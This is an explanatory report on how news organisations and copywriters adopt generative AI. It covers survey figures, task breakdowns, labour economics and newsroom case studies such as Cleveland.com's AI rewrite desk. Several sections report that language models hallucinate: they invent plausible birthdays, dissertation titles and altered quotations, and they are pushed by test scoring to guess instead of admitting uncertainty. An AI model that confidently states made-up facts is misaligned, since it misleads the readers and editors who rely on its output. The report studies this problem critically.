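# Generative AI in journalism and copywriting: how employers adopt it and what follows for jobs and quality

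## What is generative AI, and which parts of a writer's job can it do?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to an instruction. Most writers use it in the form of a language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar tools, which writes text by predicting likely next words. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, news organisations, advertising agencies and marketing departments have given such tools to their journalists and to their copywriters, who write promotional text such as advertisements, product descriptions and marketing emails. Some employers want help only with chores like typing up interviews, while others let the tool draft what they publish. Text is called AI-assisted when a human author used a tool for part of the work, and AI-generated when the tool did most of the drafting.

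### How a language model writes, and why it makes things up

*Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books and encyclopaedias, and learns to predict the next token. The developer then trains it on instructions paired with suitable answers, and often on human preferences between answers. A user can then type a request, such as "summarise this report in 100 words", and the model composes a reply one token at a time.

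The text used in pre-training doesn't come with labels marking statements as true or false. A model can still learn correct spelling and grammar from enough text because they follow patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, and a model that has not seen a person's birthday can still produce a plausible date. A fluent statement that is false or absent from its source, such as an invented quotation, is called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) estimate a minimum error rate in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model straight out of pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen only once is a fair estimate of the share never seen. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation,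 they got three plausible but wrong titles.

Later training reduces the problem without removing it, partly because of how developers score their models. On most tests, "I don't know" scores nothing and a correct guess scores a point. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The older model still scored higher on the usual measure, the share of right answers, by 24% to 22%.

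This matters more for news than for most writing, because news consists largely of facts that have appeared once or not at all, such as a witness's name or the vote at last night's meeting. Tools that look up documents before answering do better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) lists such retrieval among the effective remedies, though hallucinations persist even in the best models.

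### Automated news before 2022

Software was writing news for paying customers well before ChatGPT, but it worked quite differently. A programmer wrote sentences with blanks in them, and the program used rules to choose among the sentences and filled the blanks from a table of data. For company earnings reports, according to Harvard's *Automation at The Associated Press*, the program compared a company's results with analysts' forecasts and chose the story's angle based on the size of the difference.

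The best-known case is the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. In a Q&A quoted by the journalism institute Poynter (2014), AP's managing editor, Lou Ferrara, wrote that the agency would go from 300 hand-written earnings stories a quarter to as many as 4,400 automated ones, with no job cuts. By January 2015 the figure had reached 3,000 (Poynter, 2015). Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, told White (*Automated earnings stories multiply*) that automation had freed about 20% of the time staff spent on earnings reports. She also said that the automated stories had far fewer errors than the manual ones, and that nearly all the remaining errors came from a wrong number typed in at the start. These are the agency's own estimates, but the point about errors follows from the method, since a template can print only what somebody put into it.

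Sports results also suited automation. *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a *Washington Post* bot that posted scores and medal counts on Twitter during the 2016 Olympics. Most commercial products for turning data into text still used templates in 2020, according to a survey by Robert Dale cited in *Document Automation Architectures* (2023).

A language model can turn a court ruling, a press release or a page of notes into a story, a summary or a tweet, without a table of data or pre-written sentences. But nothing it writes is guaranteed to be accurate. Van Miltenburg and Lin describe a trade-off between rule-based text, which is accurate but sometimes stiff, and model-written text, which is fluent but sometimes false. They still consider templates the most reliable choice for text that nobody checks before publication.

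### Two pieces of work, step by step

Publishers use the term "editorial workflow" for the steps from finding a story or receiving a brief to publishing the text. For a local reporter covering a council's plan to close a library, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. Finding the story. The reporter reads agendas, reports and tips. Condensing a 300-page budget is text to text. Seeing that the library on page 212 is the news takes knowledge of the town as well.
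2. Interviewing. The reporter talks to the librarian, the councillor and the people who use the reading room. A tool can suggest questions, but this step brings in information that no document yet holds. Not text to text.
3. Transcribing. Recorded speech becomes written words. Text to text, near enough.
4. Drafting. Turning notes and transcripts into paragraphs is text to text. Deciding what to lead with, and whether the notes support it, is not.
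5. Editing. Cutting for length and fixing grammar are text to text. Checking the closure date with the council, or asking a lawyer about a quotation, is not.
6. Writing the headline. Text to text.
7. Making versions for other platforms: a newsletter item, a social media post, an audio script, a translation. Text to text, all of it.

Language models are best suited to the steps that turn one text into another. The model does not have to supply the facts, because the reporter gives it the source material, and a person can check the output against that material line by line. (Checking AI output before publication is known as human review.) The model can still make mistakes, and *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of AI in journalism, names hallucination as the major risk in summarising documents. An editor who has the document can catch a mistake in the summary,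 but has nothing to compare a made-up fact to if the model drafted the story from a one-line instruction.

When a company that sells hiking boots wants a launch email, the client and the copywriter first agree on a brief covering who the email is for, what it offers and how it should sound. They do this mostly through conversation. Much of the research that follows is text to text, such as condensing the technical specification, a few hundred customer reviews and rivals' advertisements, though phoning customers is not. Drafting is almost entirely text to text, since the brief and the research already contain most of what the email needs. Van Miltenburg and Lin note that companies were generating product descriptions from specifications before ChatGPT existed.

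Then the client has to approve the draft, and somebody has to check that a claim such as "waterproof" is true. These steps require judgement and responsibility, so they are not text-to-text tasks. Testing is a measurement task, in which the company sends two versions to random halves of a mailing list and counts the clicks. The last step is rewriting the message for other audiences, languages or ad sizes, which is text to text again and can produce dozens of versions for a single campaign.

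Generative AI can thus do a larger share of copywriting than of reporting. Copywriting also involves fewer facts, and the client usually has them to hand. Employers can now combine several of these steps by using an AI agent, a language model set up to carry out a multi-step task on its own. An agent might read the reviews, write ten drafts and cut each to size. This reduces the work of moving between steps, but a person still has to conduct any missing interview, and the client still has to give consent.

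### A task is not a job

A reporter's job combines transcribing with many other tasks, and figures on how well AI suits an occupation usually describe individual tasks rather than the whole job. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) sorted 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024 by the work activities they involved. They then scored each occupation by how many of its activities people brought to the chatbot, how often the chatbot completed them, and how much of each activity it could cover. Media and communication workers, a group that includes journalists and writers, scored 0.38, the highest of all the groups. Advertising, marketing and public relations managers scored 0.18. The scores are more useful as a ranking than as absolute numbers, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

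Tomlinson and colleagues, all Microsoft employees at the time, warn against reading job losses into such scores. A hypothetical agency shows why. Its ten copywriters each work 40 hours a week and spend four hours on each text, two of them drafting, so they produce 100 texts a week. If a tool takes over the drafting and clients still want 100 texts, five writers can do the work. If the agency lowers its prices and clients order 200, it needs all ten writers, and at 300 it needs fifteen. If each AI draft takes an hour to correct, 100 texts need seven and a half writers.

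So the number of jobs depends on how much time the tool really saves and how much more customers buy when the price drops. *AI and jobs*, a review of the economics by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), adds a third influence, the appearance of new tasks for people to do. It also includes a warning from the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues about "so-so automation", in which the machine is only slightly better than the worker. The employer saves a little by switching, but prices hardly fall, so orders don't rise enough to replace the lost jobs.

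Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of the cash machine, which took over a core task of bank tellers yet led to more teller jobs, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The example covers only the years when teller jobs were rising. It is far less certain that readers want many more articles, or shoppers many more emails.

Pay can change independently of the number of jobs. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, wages tend to rise when a tool takes over the part of a job that needs little expertise, because fewer people can do the harder work that remains. When the tool supplies the expertise, more people qualify for the job and wages tend to fall. The first case applies to a reporter who no longer has to do transcription, and the second may apply to a copywriter whose skill was writing polished sentences.

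### What counts as evidence

Surveys of writers or their managers are the only practical way to learn which tasks people hand over to AI and how they feel about it. But the answers are self-reported. People who like the tools may be more likely to respond, and people whose employers ban them may not report using them. "Uses AI" can also mean every hour or only once. A survey cannot show whether the work improved or whether anyone lost a job because of AI.

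Audits run a large number of published articles through an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote them. One team did this with American newspapers. Audits don't rely on people admitting that they used AI, but they are weakened by the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly labels as AI. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 articles, of which AI wrote 200, and the detector catches all 200 but has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag 98 of the 9,800 human articles, so about a third of the articles it flags will be human-written. That proportion rises as AI text becomes rarer. Audits also miss AI that was used only to transcribe an interview, and they cannot show whether an article is accurate or whether the editor knew AI was used.

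Experiments give a generative AI tool to some people at random and withhold it from others, so any difference in speed or quality comes from the tool. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains across many occupations of roughly 20–60% in controlled settings and 15–30% in real workplaces. This gap is a reason for caution about laboratory results. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and some participants simply pasted in the tool's output. A short experiment also can't show what an employer does with the time saved.

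Employment data, such as payroll records, job advertisements and freelance platform records, show what happened to jobs and pay but cannot on their own show why, because newsrooms were shrinking before 2022 and advertising budgets rise and fall with the economy. Payroll records also leave out freelancers, who do much of the writing in both trades.

Economists often use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI from other influences. This method compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. One team applied it to Danish payroll records. In an invented example, one of two sets of marketing firms gave its writers a chatbot in 2023.

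| | Writers in 2022 | Writers in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the chatbot | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Firms without it | 1,000 | 940 | −6% |

The firms with the chatbot (top row) lost 100 writing jobs, but the firms without it also shrank, by 6%, presumably for reasons that affected everyone. Had the firms with the chatbot shrunk at the same rate, they would have had 940 writers in 2024. They had 900, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is a loss of 40 jobs, or four percentage points.

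The method assumes that the two groups of firms would have followed the same trend without the chatbot. If firms bought the chatbot because they were already losing clients, the method attributes the effects of that earlier decline to the chatbot. Researchers check for this by comparing the two groups' trends in the years before 2023. A harder problem arises if the firms with the chatbot cut their prices and took clients from the rest. Then the chatbot also caused some of the 60 job losses in the bottom row, and the estimate of 40 is too low.

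## How many journalists and copywriters use generative AI, and for which tasks?

In surveys from early 2026, between 54% and 82% of journalists said they used AI at work, as did 74% of British copywriters. Much of the variation among journalists comes from how pollsters chose respondents and worded questions. The findings on tasks are more consistent. Journalists mostly use the tools to process material they already have and to get ideas, while marketing writers are much more willing to have the tools write for them.

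### The main surveys

*AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (2025) is the most careful survey of journalists, and also the oldest. Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher questioned a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists for Oxford's Reuters Institute in the second half of 2024.

Three companies that sell services to the public relations (PR) industry poll journalists every year. The latest results are in Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026), Muck Rack's *State of Journalism 2026* and, for Australia, Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* (2026). Most of Muck Rack's 897 respondents work in the United States, according to MediaPost.

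The British copywriters' network ProCopywriters has surveyed its trade for ten years, most recently in the *Copywriter Survey 2026*. The agency Gotham Ghostwriters and the author Josh Bernoff gave the same questionnaire to journalists, marketing writers and several other kinds of writer. Publishers Weekly summarised the results in *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025).

*Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) covers whole newsrooms. The researchers worked for FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. Most of their respondents were senior editors or chief executives.

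| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurman and colleagues | Aug–Nov 2024 | 1,004 UK journalists | Any AI, including rule-based automation, for any of 31 tasks | 56% weekly; 16% never |
| Gotham and Bernoff | Summer 2025 | 1,190 professional writers, plus 291 fiction authors | AI tools, at least sometimes | 44% of journalists; 73% of content marketing writers |
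| Medianet | Jan 2026 | 803 Australian journalists | Generative AI, used personally | 54% |
| Cision | Jan–Feb 2026 | 1,899 media professionals in 19 markets | Generative AI, in the past year | 79% |
| Muck Rack | Jan–Mar 2026 | 897 journalists, mostly American | Any tool on a list | 82% |
| ProCopywriters | Feb 2026 | 573 UK commercial writers | Generative AI at work | 74% |
| Lambertini and colleagues | Mar–Apr 2026 | 448 newsrooms in 86 countries | AI in each kind of work | 78% for transcription and translation |

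### Why the figures for journalists run from 54% to 82%

Thurman and colleagues first asked journalists how often they worked with AI, and 36% answered "never". They then asked the same journalists about each of 31 tasks, from transcription to page layout. This time only 16% had never used AI, and the share using it every week rose from 34% to 56%. Thurman and colleagues think the list jogged people's memories. A reporter who uses a transcription app, for example, may not think of it as AI until asked about transcription. Asking about specific tasks therefore changed the result by about 20 points, most of the gap between 54% and 82%.

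The share of writers counted as AI users also depends on how often they must use it to qualify. On the task list, 27% of the UK journalists used AI daily, 56% at least weekly and 72% at least monthly. Gotham and Bernoff's figure of 61% for professional writers combines 26% who use AI daily, 19% who use it weekly and 16% who use it sometimes, according to MarketingProfs.

Muck Rack's figure of 82% depends on what counts as AI. The company showed journalists a list of tools, and the 82% are everyone except the 18% who used "none of the listed tools" (also quoted in Media Minute's *Tool Of The Trade*, 2026). The list included ChatGPT (47%), Google's Gemini (22%) and Anthropic's Claude (12%), but also transcription tools (40%), so a journalist who used only transcription software counts as an AI user. Cision polled journalists in the same months and asked only about generative AI. More than a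 third of its North American respondents did not use it, so fewer than 67% did, at least 15 points below Muck Rack's figure for a mostly American sample.

The list of tools may also explain a surprising jump in Muck Rack's own figures, from 28% in 2024 to 77% a year later. Jotup's *Muck Rack Survey* gives the 2024 figure, along with another 20% who planned to explore AI. Some of the growth was surely real, but "plan to explore" sounds like an answer to a direct question about AI, and a list of tools identifies many more users.

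Cision's 79% has a different weakness in that it depends on the mix of countries surveyed. The company reports that just over a third of journalists in North America don't use generative AI, against 30% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and only 11% in Asia-Pacific. Unless Cision weighted its answers, those rates produce an overall 21% of non-users only if about half of the respondents were in Asia-Pacific. Without the Asia-Pacific respondents, the share using generative AI would have been at most 70%.

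A change in the mix of countries could also explain part of the fall in non-users from 33% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, but not all of it, because non-use within North America fell from 49% to just over a third.

The choice of respondents may also affect the figures. Cision emailed the people in its own media database, who include influencers and bloggers as well as journalists, and opened the survey to users of its press-release service. People who use such a service and answer its survey may well be more comfortable with new software than the average reporter. The sponsors also have commercial interests. Cision's report is a guide for PR staff on how to pitch to journalists, and the company sells them AI-era media tools. But a sponsor's interest can't be the main reason for the high figures, because Medianet is also a PR platform and its figure is the lowest of the three.

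When surveys ask only about generative AI, their results are much closer. Medianet's figure is 54% for Australia, and Cision's are under 67% for North America and 70% for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. These figures suggest that between half and 70% of journalists in those places used it by early 2026. How many use it every week is much less certain. The UK survey has the best data on frequency, but its fieldwork ended in 2024 and its definition of AI covered much more than language models.

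Use has grown. Medianet's figure was 37% in 2024, and ProCopywriters' rose from 59% to 69% in 2025 and then to 74%, over two years in all. These comparisons are more reliable than those between different surveys because each is between rounds of the same survey.

Gotham and Bernoff's survey is the most useful for comparing journalists with copywriters because everyone answered the same questions. In summer 2025, 44% of the journalists used AI, compared with 73% of content marketing writers and 84% of those who write "thought leadership" (articles that promote an executive's or company's expertise). Only fiction authors (42%) and copy editors (33%) used it less than journalists. Copywriters probably use it more partly because, as the previous section explained, more of their work consists of turning one text into another.

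### Which tasks journalists hand over

The table below ranks tasks by how many UK journalists used AI for them at least once a month in late 2024. It also includes newer figures from Cision and Medianet.

Medianet reports that 50% use AI to summarise documents and 66% use ChatGPT. These must be percentages of the journalists who use generative AI, because only 54% of its respondents use it at all. The last column converts them to percentages of all the journalists Medianet surveyed.

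| Task | UK, at least monthly, 2024 | 19 markets, past year, 2026 | Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or captioning | 49% | 41%, including summaries of interviews | 25% |
| Translating | 33% | – | – |
| Checking grammar, copy-editing | 30% | – | 21% |
| Researching stories | 22% | 43%, including fact-checking | 24% |
| Brainstorming | 16% | 48%, including headlines | – |
| Writing parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% | – | – |
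| Checking facts and sources | 12% | – | – |
| Writing first drafts | 10% | 27%, as "content creation" | – |
| Summarising documents | – | – | 27% |

A dash means there is no separate figure. Thurman and colleagues found that 71% of UK journalists had never used AI for summarising, which places it just behind story research. Making pictures, sound or video with AI was rare, at 6%, 4% and 2%.

Transcription is by far the most common use of AI among UK journalists, but grammar checking is the most common daily use (14%), followed by transcription (8%), translation (5%), and headlines and story research (4% each). This is probably because reporters write every day but may record an interview only once or twice a week.

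Journalists use AI most for tasks where they already have the source and can check the result against it. Thurman and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that accuracy problems matter less in language processing than in fact-checking or breaking news. Lambertini and colleagues report, based on what newsroom leaders told them, that 78% of newsrooms use AI in some way for transcription and translation, but typically only 21–40% use it for other kinds of work. They think reputation explains the difference, because mistakes in drafts, story ideas and images reach the audience, who blame the journalist for them.

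These two explanations overlap, and neither accounts for everything in the table. Brainstorming tops Cision's list because a bad idea is easy to discard. Research is harder to explain, because there the tool may supply facts the reporter doesn't have, and that is where hallucination does the most damage. Cision's 43% is difficult to interpret because it combines asking a chatbot for background with asking it whether a claim is true, which is far riskier.

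In the UK survey, story research ranks fourth among the tasks for which journalists use AI, but eighth among the tasks for which they have seen their news outlet use it. Thurman and colleagues suggest that some journalists may be uncomfortable telling colleagues that they use AI this way.

Writing full drafts is one of the less common uses of AI, though the figure depends on the question asked. The UK figure is 10% for use at least once a month. Cision's 27% covers "content creation" over a year, which could mean an article, a newsletter blurb or an Instagram post. In *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (2026), Cision's Guy Abramo concludes that the story itself remains in human hands, without mentioning the 27%. That conclusion is too reassuring, since more than a quarter of Cision's respondents had used the tools to make some kind of content. A later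 section uses detector audits to examine what was published.

Very few newsrooms let AI work alone. Lambertini and colleagues asked leaders whether their AI was experimental, assisted a person or was "fully agentic", meaning that AI agents did the work. For transcription and translation, 10% chose "fully agentic", and 4% or fewer chose it for any other task.

### Which tasks copywriters hand over

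The task figures for copywriters come from broader groups of communication professionals. TEXT (2026), a research centre at Aarhus University, surveyed 155 of them in Denmark in November and December 2025, including copywriters, speechwriters, PR advisers and some journalists. The respondents were recruited through a consulting firm and had an average age of 50, and 92% used AI. Cision polled PR professionals for its report *Inside PR 2026* and found that 91% used generative AI.

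| Task | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ideas | 73% | PR professionals (Cision) |
| Research | 71% | Danish communication professionals (TEXT) |
| Writing and refining text | 68% | PR professionals (Cision) |
| Generating text to edit further | 63% | Professional writers who use AI (Publishers Weekly) |
| First drafts | 49% | Danish communication professionals |
| Emails | 35% | Danish communication professionals |
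| Social media posts | 32% | Danish communication professionals |
| Generating text for publication | 7% | Professional writers who use AI |

Research and generating ideas are the most common uses here too. The clearest difference from journalism is in drafting. About half of the Danish professionals use AI for first drafts, while 10% of UK journalists do so at least monthly. The Danish survey is a year newer and did not set a monthly threshold, so the true gap is smaller than five to one, though only a very large correction would close it.

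Most of these writers edit AI drafts before sending them out. Among the Danish professionals, 59% edit AI output extensively almost every time, and another 35% do so frequently. One of them told TEXT that the tool gets about 80% of the way but that its facts can't be trusted. That fits the gap between the 63% and the 7% in the table, both from Gotham and Bernoff's survey. By the definitions in the previous section, most of this text probably falls between AI-assisted and AI-generated, depending on how much of the draft remains after editing.

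In *Seeking Commenters for the 2026 Survey Report* (2026), ProCopywriters reports that nearly three in ten finished pieces of copy contain AI-generated content when they reach the client. Copywriters reported this themselves, and a piece might count even if AI wrote only one sentence of it.

### Who uses the tools most

Thurman and colleagues break down the answers by group in *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, the web edition of their Reuters Institute report. The percentages are consistent with the 34% who reported weekly use on the general question, so the differences between groups are more informative than the percentages themselves.

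Among journalists under 30, 42% used AI at least weekly, against 29% of those aged 50 or over. Men used it slightly more than women, at 36% and 30%. Seniority matters more than age or gender, at least for heavy use. Among journalists with the most managerial authority, 18% used AI every day, three times the share among those with limited editorial responsibility.

Managers use AI more even though they tend to be older, and older journalists use it less. Thurman and colleagues offer several explanations. Some managers have the job of promoting AI, while ordinary reporters worry about what it does to the meaning of their work. Newsroom rules may also restrict managers less. The BBC, for example, is more open to AI that helps staff with information and analysis than to AI that writes what it publishes.

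AI use also varies by beat, with 43% of business journalists using it weekly compared with 21% of lifestyle journalists. Thurman and colleagues attribute this to the data and deadlines in business news. Of journalists who produce only one format, such as text, 48% used AI at least monthly, compared with 62% of those who produce five or more. Journalists who produce more formats may be using AI to cope with the extra work, or AI may have allowed them to take on the extra formats. Photojournalists used AI less.

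Thurman and colleagues found that freelancers used AI about as often as staff after controlling for age and gender. Before 2022, newsroom automation required an employer with money and programmers, but now anybody can use ChatGPT.

Employers differ in how much they have adopted AI. About 60% of UK journalists reported at least some AI in their newsroom, and nearly all of them described it as limited. Use was somewhat more extensive at newspapers, at commercial rather than publicly owned media, and at outlets belonging to conglomerates. In the *Future Newsrooms Study*, 22% of newsrooms had an AI lead embedded in the editorial team, and almost half of these reported both widespread use and widespread understanding of AI. Newsrooms with no AI lead, or with one outside the newsroom, reported the least use and understanding. Lambertini and colleagues conclude that embedding an AI lead raises adoption.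 It might, but newsrooms already keen on AI are also the most likely to create the post.

Occupation seems to affect AI use more than age does. The Danish communication professionals were 50 years old on average and had 18 years of experience, yet nearly all used AI, and half used it every day. Judging by the pattern in British newsrooms, people of that age and experience would have been slow to adopt it.

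### What holds the others back

Lambertini and colleagues asked newsroom leaders what was preventing wider use of AI. The most common answer was a lack of technical skills or AI expertise (61%), followed by cultural resistance or scepticism (52%) and unclear uses or direction (45%). Fewer cited money (29%), data systems (28%), missing guidelines (27%) or legal worries (21%), and only 7% cited union agreements.

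Cultural resistance was one of the barriers to using AI for 52% of newsrooms, according to *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026), an article Press Gazette ran in partnership with FT Strategies. The article calls it the biggest barrier for these newsrooms, but respondents could choose several answers. The 52% is based on only 216 of the 448 respondents.

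The same study also found that 61% of newsrooms had no formal training, which is separate from its 61% figure for skills. Some of these newsrooms train staff ad hoc, and the figure covers training in any new skill, such as short-form video, not only AI. In the UK survey, 32% of journalists had an employer that provided AI training.

More importantly, these are managers' explanations for what their staff do. Managers may be using "cultural resistance" to describe journalists' considered objections. In the UK, 62% of journalists saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, and only 15% saw it as a large or very large opportunity. Many were "extremely concerned" about its effect on public trust (60%), on the value of accuracy (57%) and on originality (54%). Journalists who knew more about AI were more concerned, so ignorance alone doesn't explain these worries. Those who used it daily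 were much less concerned, either because using AI may reduce concern or because less concerned journalists may have started using it sooner.

Some resistance to AI comes from a bad first try. Freja Sofia Kalderén, a development editor at the Swedish media company Bonnier News, told Lambertini and colleagues that she kept meeting colleagues who had tried AI once, watched it hallucinate and given up. Bonnier responded with workshops on what AI is and what it can be good for. Participants' average satisfaction with the company's AI tools rose from 2.4 to 4.1. However, attendance was voluntary and Bonnier deliberately started with curious employees, so the increase is weak evidence of how workshops would affect those who had given up on AI.

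Another possible reason for holding back is that AI does not clearly reduce routine work. UK journalists who used AI more often were more likely to feel that they spent too much time on low-level tasks, and those who didn't use it at all were the most satisfied with the time they had for complex and creative work. Thurman and colleagues point out that using AI creates new chores, such as writing prompts and checking output. Journalists who already had a lot of routine work may also have been the first to try the tools, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

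Concern has risen along with use. In Australia, 93% of journalists worried about AI's effect on the quality of journalism in 2026, up from 79% in 2023, and 22% had lost work to generative AI or knew someone who had. The 22% is not a rate of job loss, because dozens of colleagues may know about the same redundancy.

In ProCopywriters' survey, 35% of copywriters said that a client, employer or colleague had obliged them to use AI, up from 19% a year earlier. It is unclear whether they meant a formal order or indirect pressure through rates and deadlines, and ProCopywriters later asked its readers which it was.

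ProCopywriters also asked whether people would press a button that erased generative AI from the world, and 64% would. That is at least ten points more than in 2025, but the exact rise is unclear because the organisation gives the 2025 figure as 45% in its announcement and 54% on its summary page, presumably because someone swapped the digits. Since 74% of respondents use generative AI, at least 38% both use it and would erase it, which is about half of all users. ProCopywriters doesn't know their reasons, but suggests they may be environmental, ethical or cultural.

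## How do newsrooms build AI into reporting and editing?

Most newsrooms have built AI into their work much as their journalists already use it, to process material that somebody has gathered. Their tools scan public records for leads, suggest headlines and turn finished stories into other formats. A few publishers let AI do more of the writing. Cleveland.com uses it to draft articles from reporters' notes, and the newspaper chain McClatchy uses it to summarise its staff's articles. Most of the business site Quartz consists of AI-assisted rewrites of other sources.

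These arrangements affect who controls a story as well as how long it takes to produce. Sorrentino and colleagues divide editorial authority into the right to decide what appears, the knowledge behind those decisions and the responsibility for them. Normally a reporter and an editor share all three. They argue that once a tool is part of the editorial workflow, some decisions pass to it without anyone choosing this, partly because its text imitates the newsroom's own voice.

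### Tools that find leads and convert finished stories

Cleveland.com is the website of the *Plain Dealer*, Ohio's largest newspaper. Its editor, Chris Quinn, has described its AI tools to readers in a series of letters. In the *Washington Post* article *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, Oremus and Nover list software that transcribes local government meetings, searches municipal websites for story leads, corrects typos, suggests headlines and drafts follow-ups to articles a reporter has already written.

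One of these tools scans transcripts of school board meetings. It alerted Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, to overcrowding at a high school. She wrote the story herself, and it led to a longer feature about rapid growth in a small farming community. Similarly, reporters at the *Midcoast Villager* in Maine get AI summaries of government meetings in the 43 towns it covers and pick out the stories worth pursuing, according to the journalism professor Kennedy (2026), in *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch*. Readers never see the tool's text, so the reporter's name goes on the story as usual. A reporter can check a false lead with a phone call, but an omission is worse because nobody follows up a vote or a complaint that the summary left out.

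Other tools convert finished work into another format. Journalists at News 5 Cleveland, a television station owned by the broadcaster Scripps, can use an AI agent that Scripps built to turn their broadcast scripts into web articles. Reporters and digital staff review the result. The station says the tool is optional and doesn't replace anyone's work. Cleveland.com has a tool that turns its reporters' podcasts into articles, and Quinn says those articles drew more than 10 million page views in 2025. Checking is fairly easy because the journalists know the source material. But a television script omits some facts that the pictures show, and a tool that receives only the script may guess at them.

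The *Philadelphia Inquirer* has an AI tool called Dewey for searching archives. Even the Philly Plain Dealer (2026), a local site that promises never to use AI to write journalism, counts Dewey among the uses of AI that make some sense. A reporter can check a search result by reading the old article, so a bad result wastes time but need not end up in print.

Larger organisations, including the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Washington Post*, use AI in parts of their journalism and have experimented with interactive chatbots, according to Oremus and Nover. Chatbots on news pages create a new problem because their answers appear beside a reporter's byline. Reporters at two Ohio newspapers have demanded that their employer remove their bylines from stories that feature a chatbot, according to Editor and Publisher's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic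 integrity concerns*.

Newsrooms also need people to build and maintain these tools. For this work, the *Houston Chronicle* created the job of AI newsroom developer, which combines technical skill with journalistic judgement, according to Editor and Publisher's *Trevor Brown named Houston Chronicle AI newsroom developer*.

In Cleveland, a developer from the newspaper's parent company, Advance Local, adapted a set of AI tools for the newsroom, including tools for finding stories and one for writing first drafts. The newsroom then had more stories than it expected, and reporters spent more time typing than ever, according to *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). Because stories were now found faster, writing became the bottleneck, and Quinn set out to speed it up.

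### The Cleveland rewrite desk

In October 2025 Quinn advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist". The name comes from an old newspaper job. Reporters in the field used to telephone their findings to "rewrite men" in the office, who turned them into finished copy, as The Lamp's *The Electronic Rewrite Man* recounts. Quinn hired Joshua Newman, a journalist from an Advance Local site in Texas, who was producing stories by mid-January 2026.

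1. The reporter gathers the facts, types up notes and quotations and sends them to the desk. For the simplest stories the reporter just forwards a press release or a meeting transcript.
2. Newman gives the material to Advance Local's in-house version of ChatGPT, with instructions, and gets back a full draft.
3. Newman edits the draft and checks it against the material.
4. The reporter reviews it before publication.

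The desk mostly handles short, straightforward stories from the suburban counties of Lorain, Lake and Geauga. The paper closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago, and Quinn says the desk has restored some of the lost coverage.

One of Drown's stories illustrates the checking involved. She sent the desk her notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers in Lorain County, and a police trade site ran what appears to be a shorter version of the resulting article, *Could Ohio Sheriff's Office Face Repossession of 41 Cruisers?* (2026). The article draws on a press release from the deputies' union and an interview with a county commissioner, David Moore. It includes several figures, such as $57,000 in overdue payments and a $7 million budget cut, and six quotations. Newman could check two of the quotations against the press release, but the other four come from the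 interview, and only Drown or a recording could confirm them.

Quotations are also what the AI most often gets wrong. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that hallucinations occur and that Newman and the reporters check for them. One would expect a language model to have trouble with quotations, because it produces them the same way as any other sentence and so may tidy up the speaker's words. Small changes of wording do little harm in ordinary prose, but readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact.

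Atassi said no error had reached publication. The desk had been running for about six weeks by then, and editors can count only the errors that somebody has noticed.

### The extra day

Quinn says the desk frees a working day a week for each reporter by taking over the writing. Atassi adds that reporters produce as many stories as before. She cites Drown's coverage of a proposed land deal in Lorain County, for which Drown sat at kitchen tables with farmers and other residents who feared losing their land.

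The claim is plausible. A reporter who produces the same number of stories in four days instead of five gets 25% more done per working hour, which is within the 15–30% range of gains that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in real workplaces. But the claim is an estimate by the two managers responsible for the project, and Quinn published it about a month after the desk started.

It also seems inconsistent with another statement by Quinn, who told Oremus and Nover that he expects the reporters covering the three counties to file four stories a day with the help of AI. Perhaps they already filed that many, or Atassi was describing the newsroom as a whole. Either way, four stories a day leaves an average of two hours for each, including the reporting, and the same reporters have to do the final check.

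The queue hasn't gone away either. In the column announcing the extra day, Quinn wrote that reporters were coming back with "more ideas than we can handle".

### Whose name goes on the story

Accounts conflict on the byline rule. Oremus and Nover describe articles that pair a reporter's name with "Advance Local Express Desk" and end with a note about AI assistance, and they treat the shared byline as a sign that AI drafted the article. According to CJR, a story carries only the reporter's name if the reporter did the reporting, even when AI wrote the draft. The Express Desk shares the byline when the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release.

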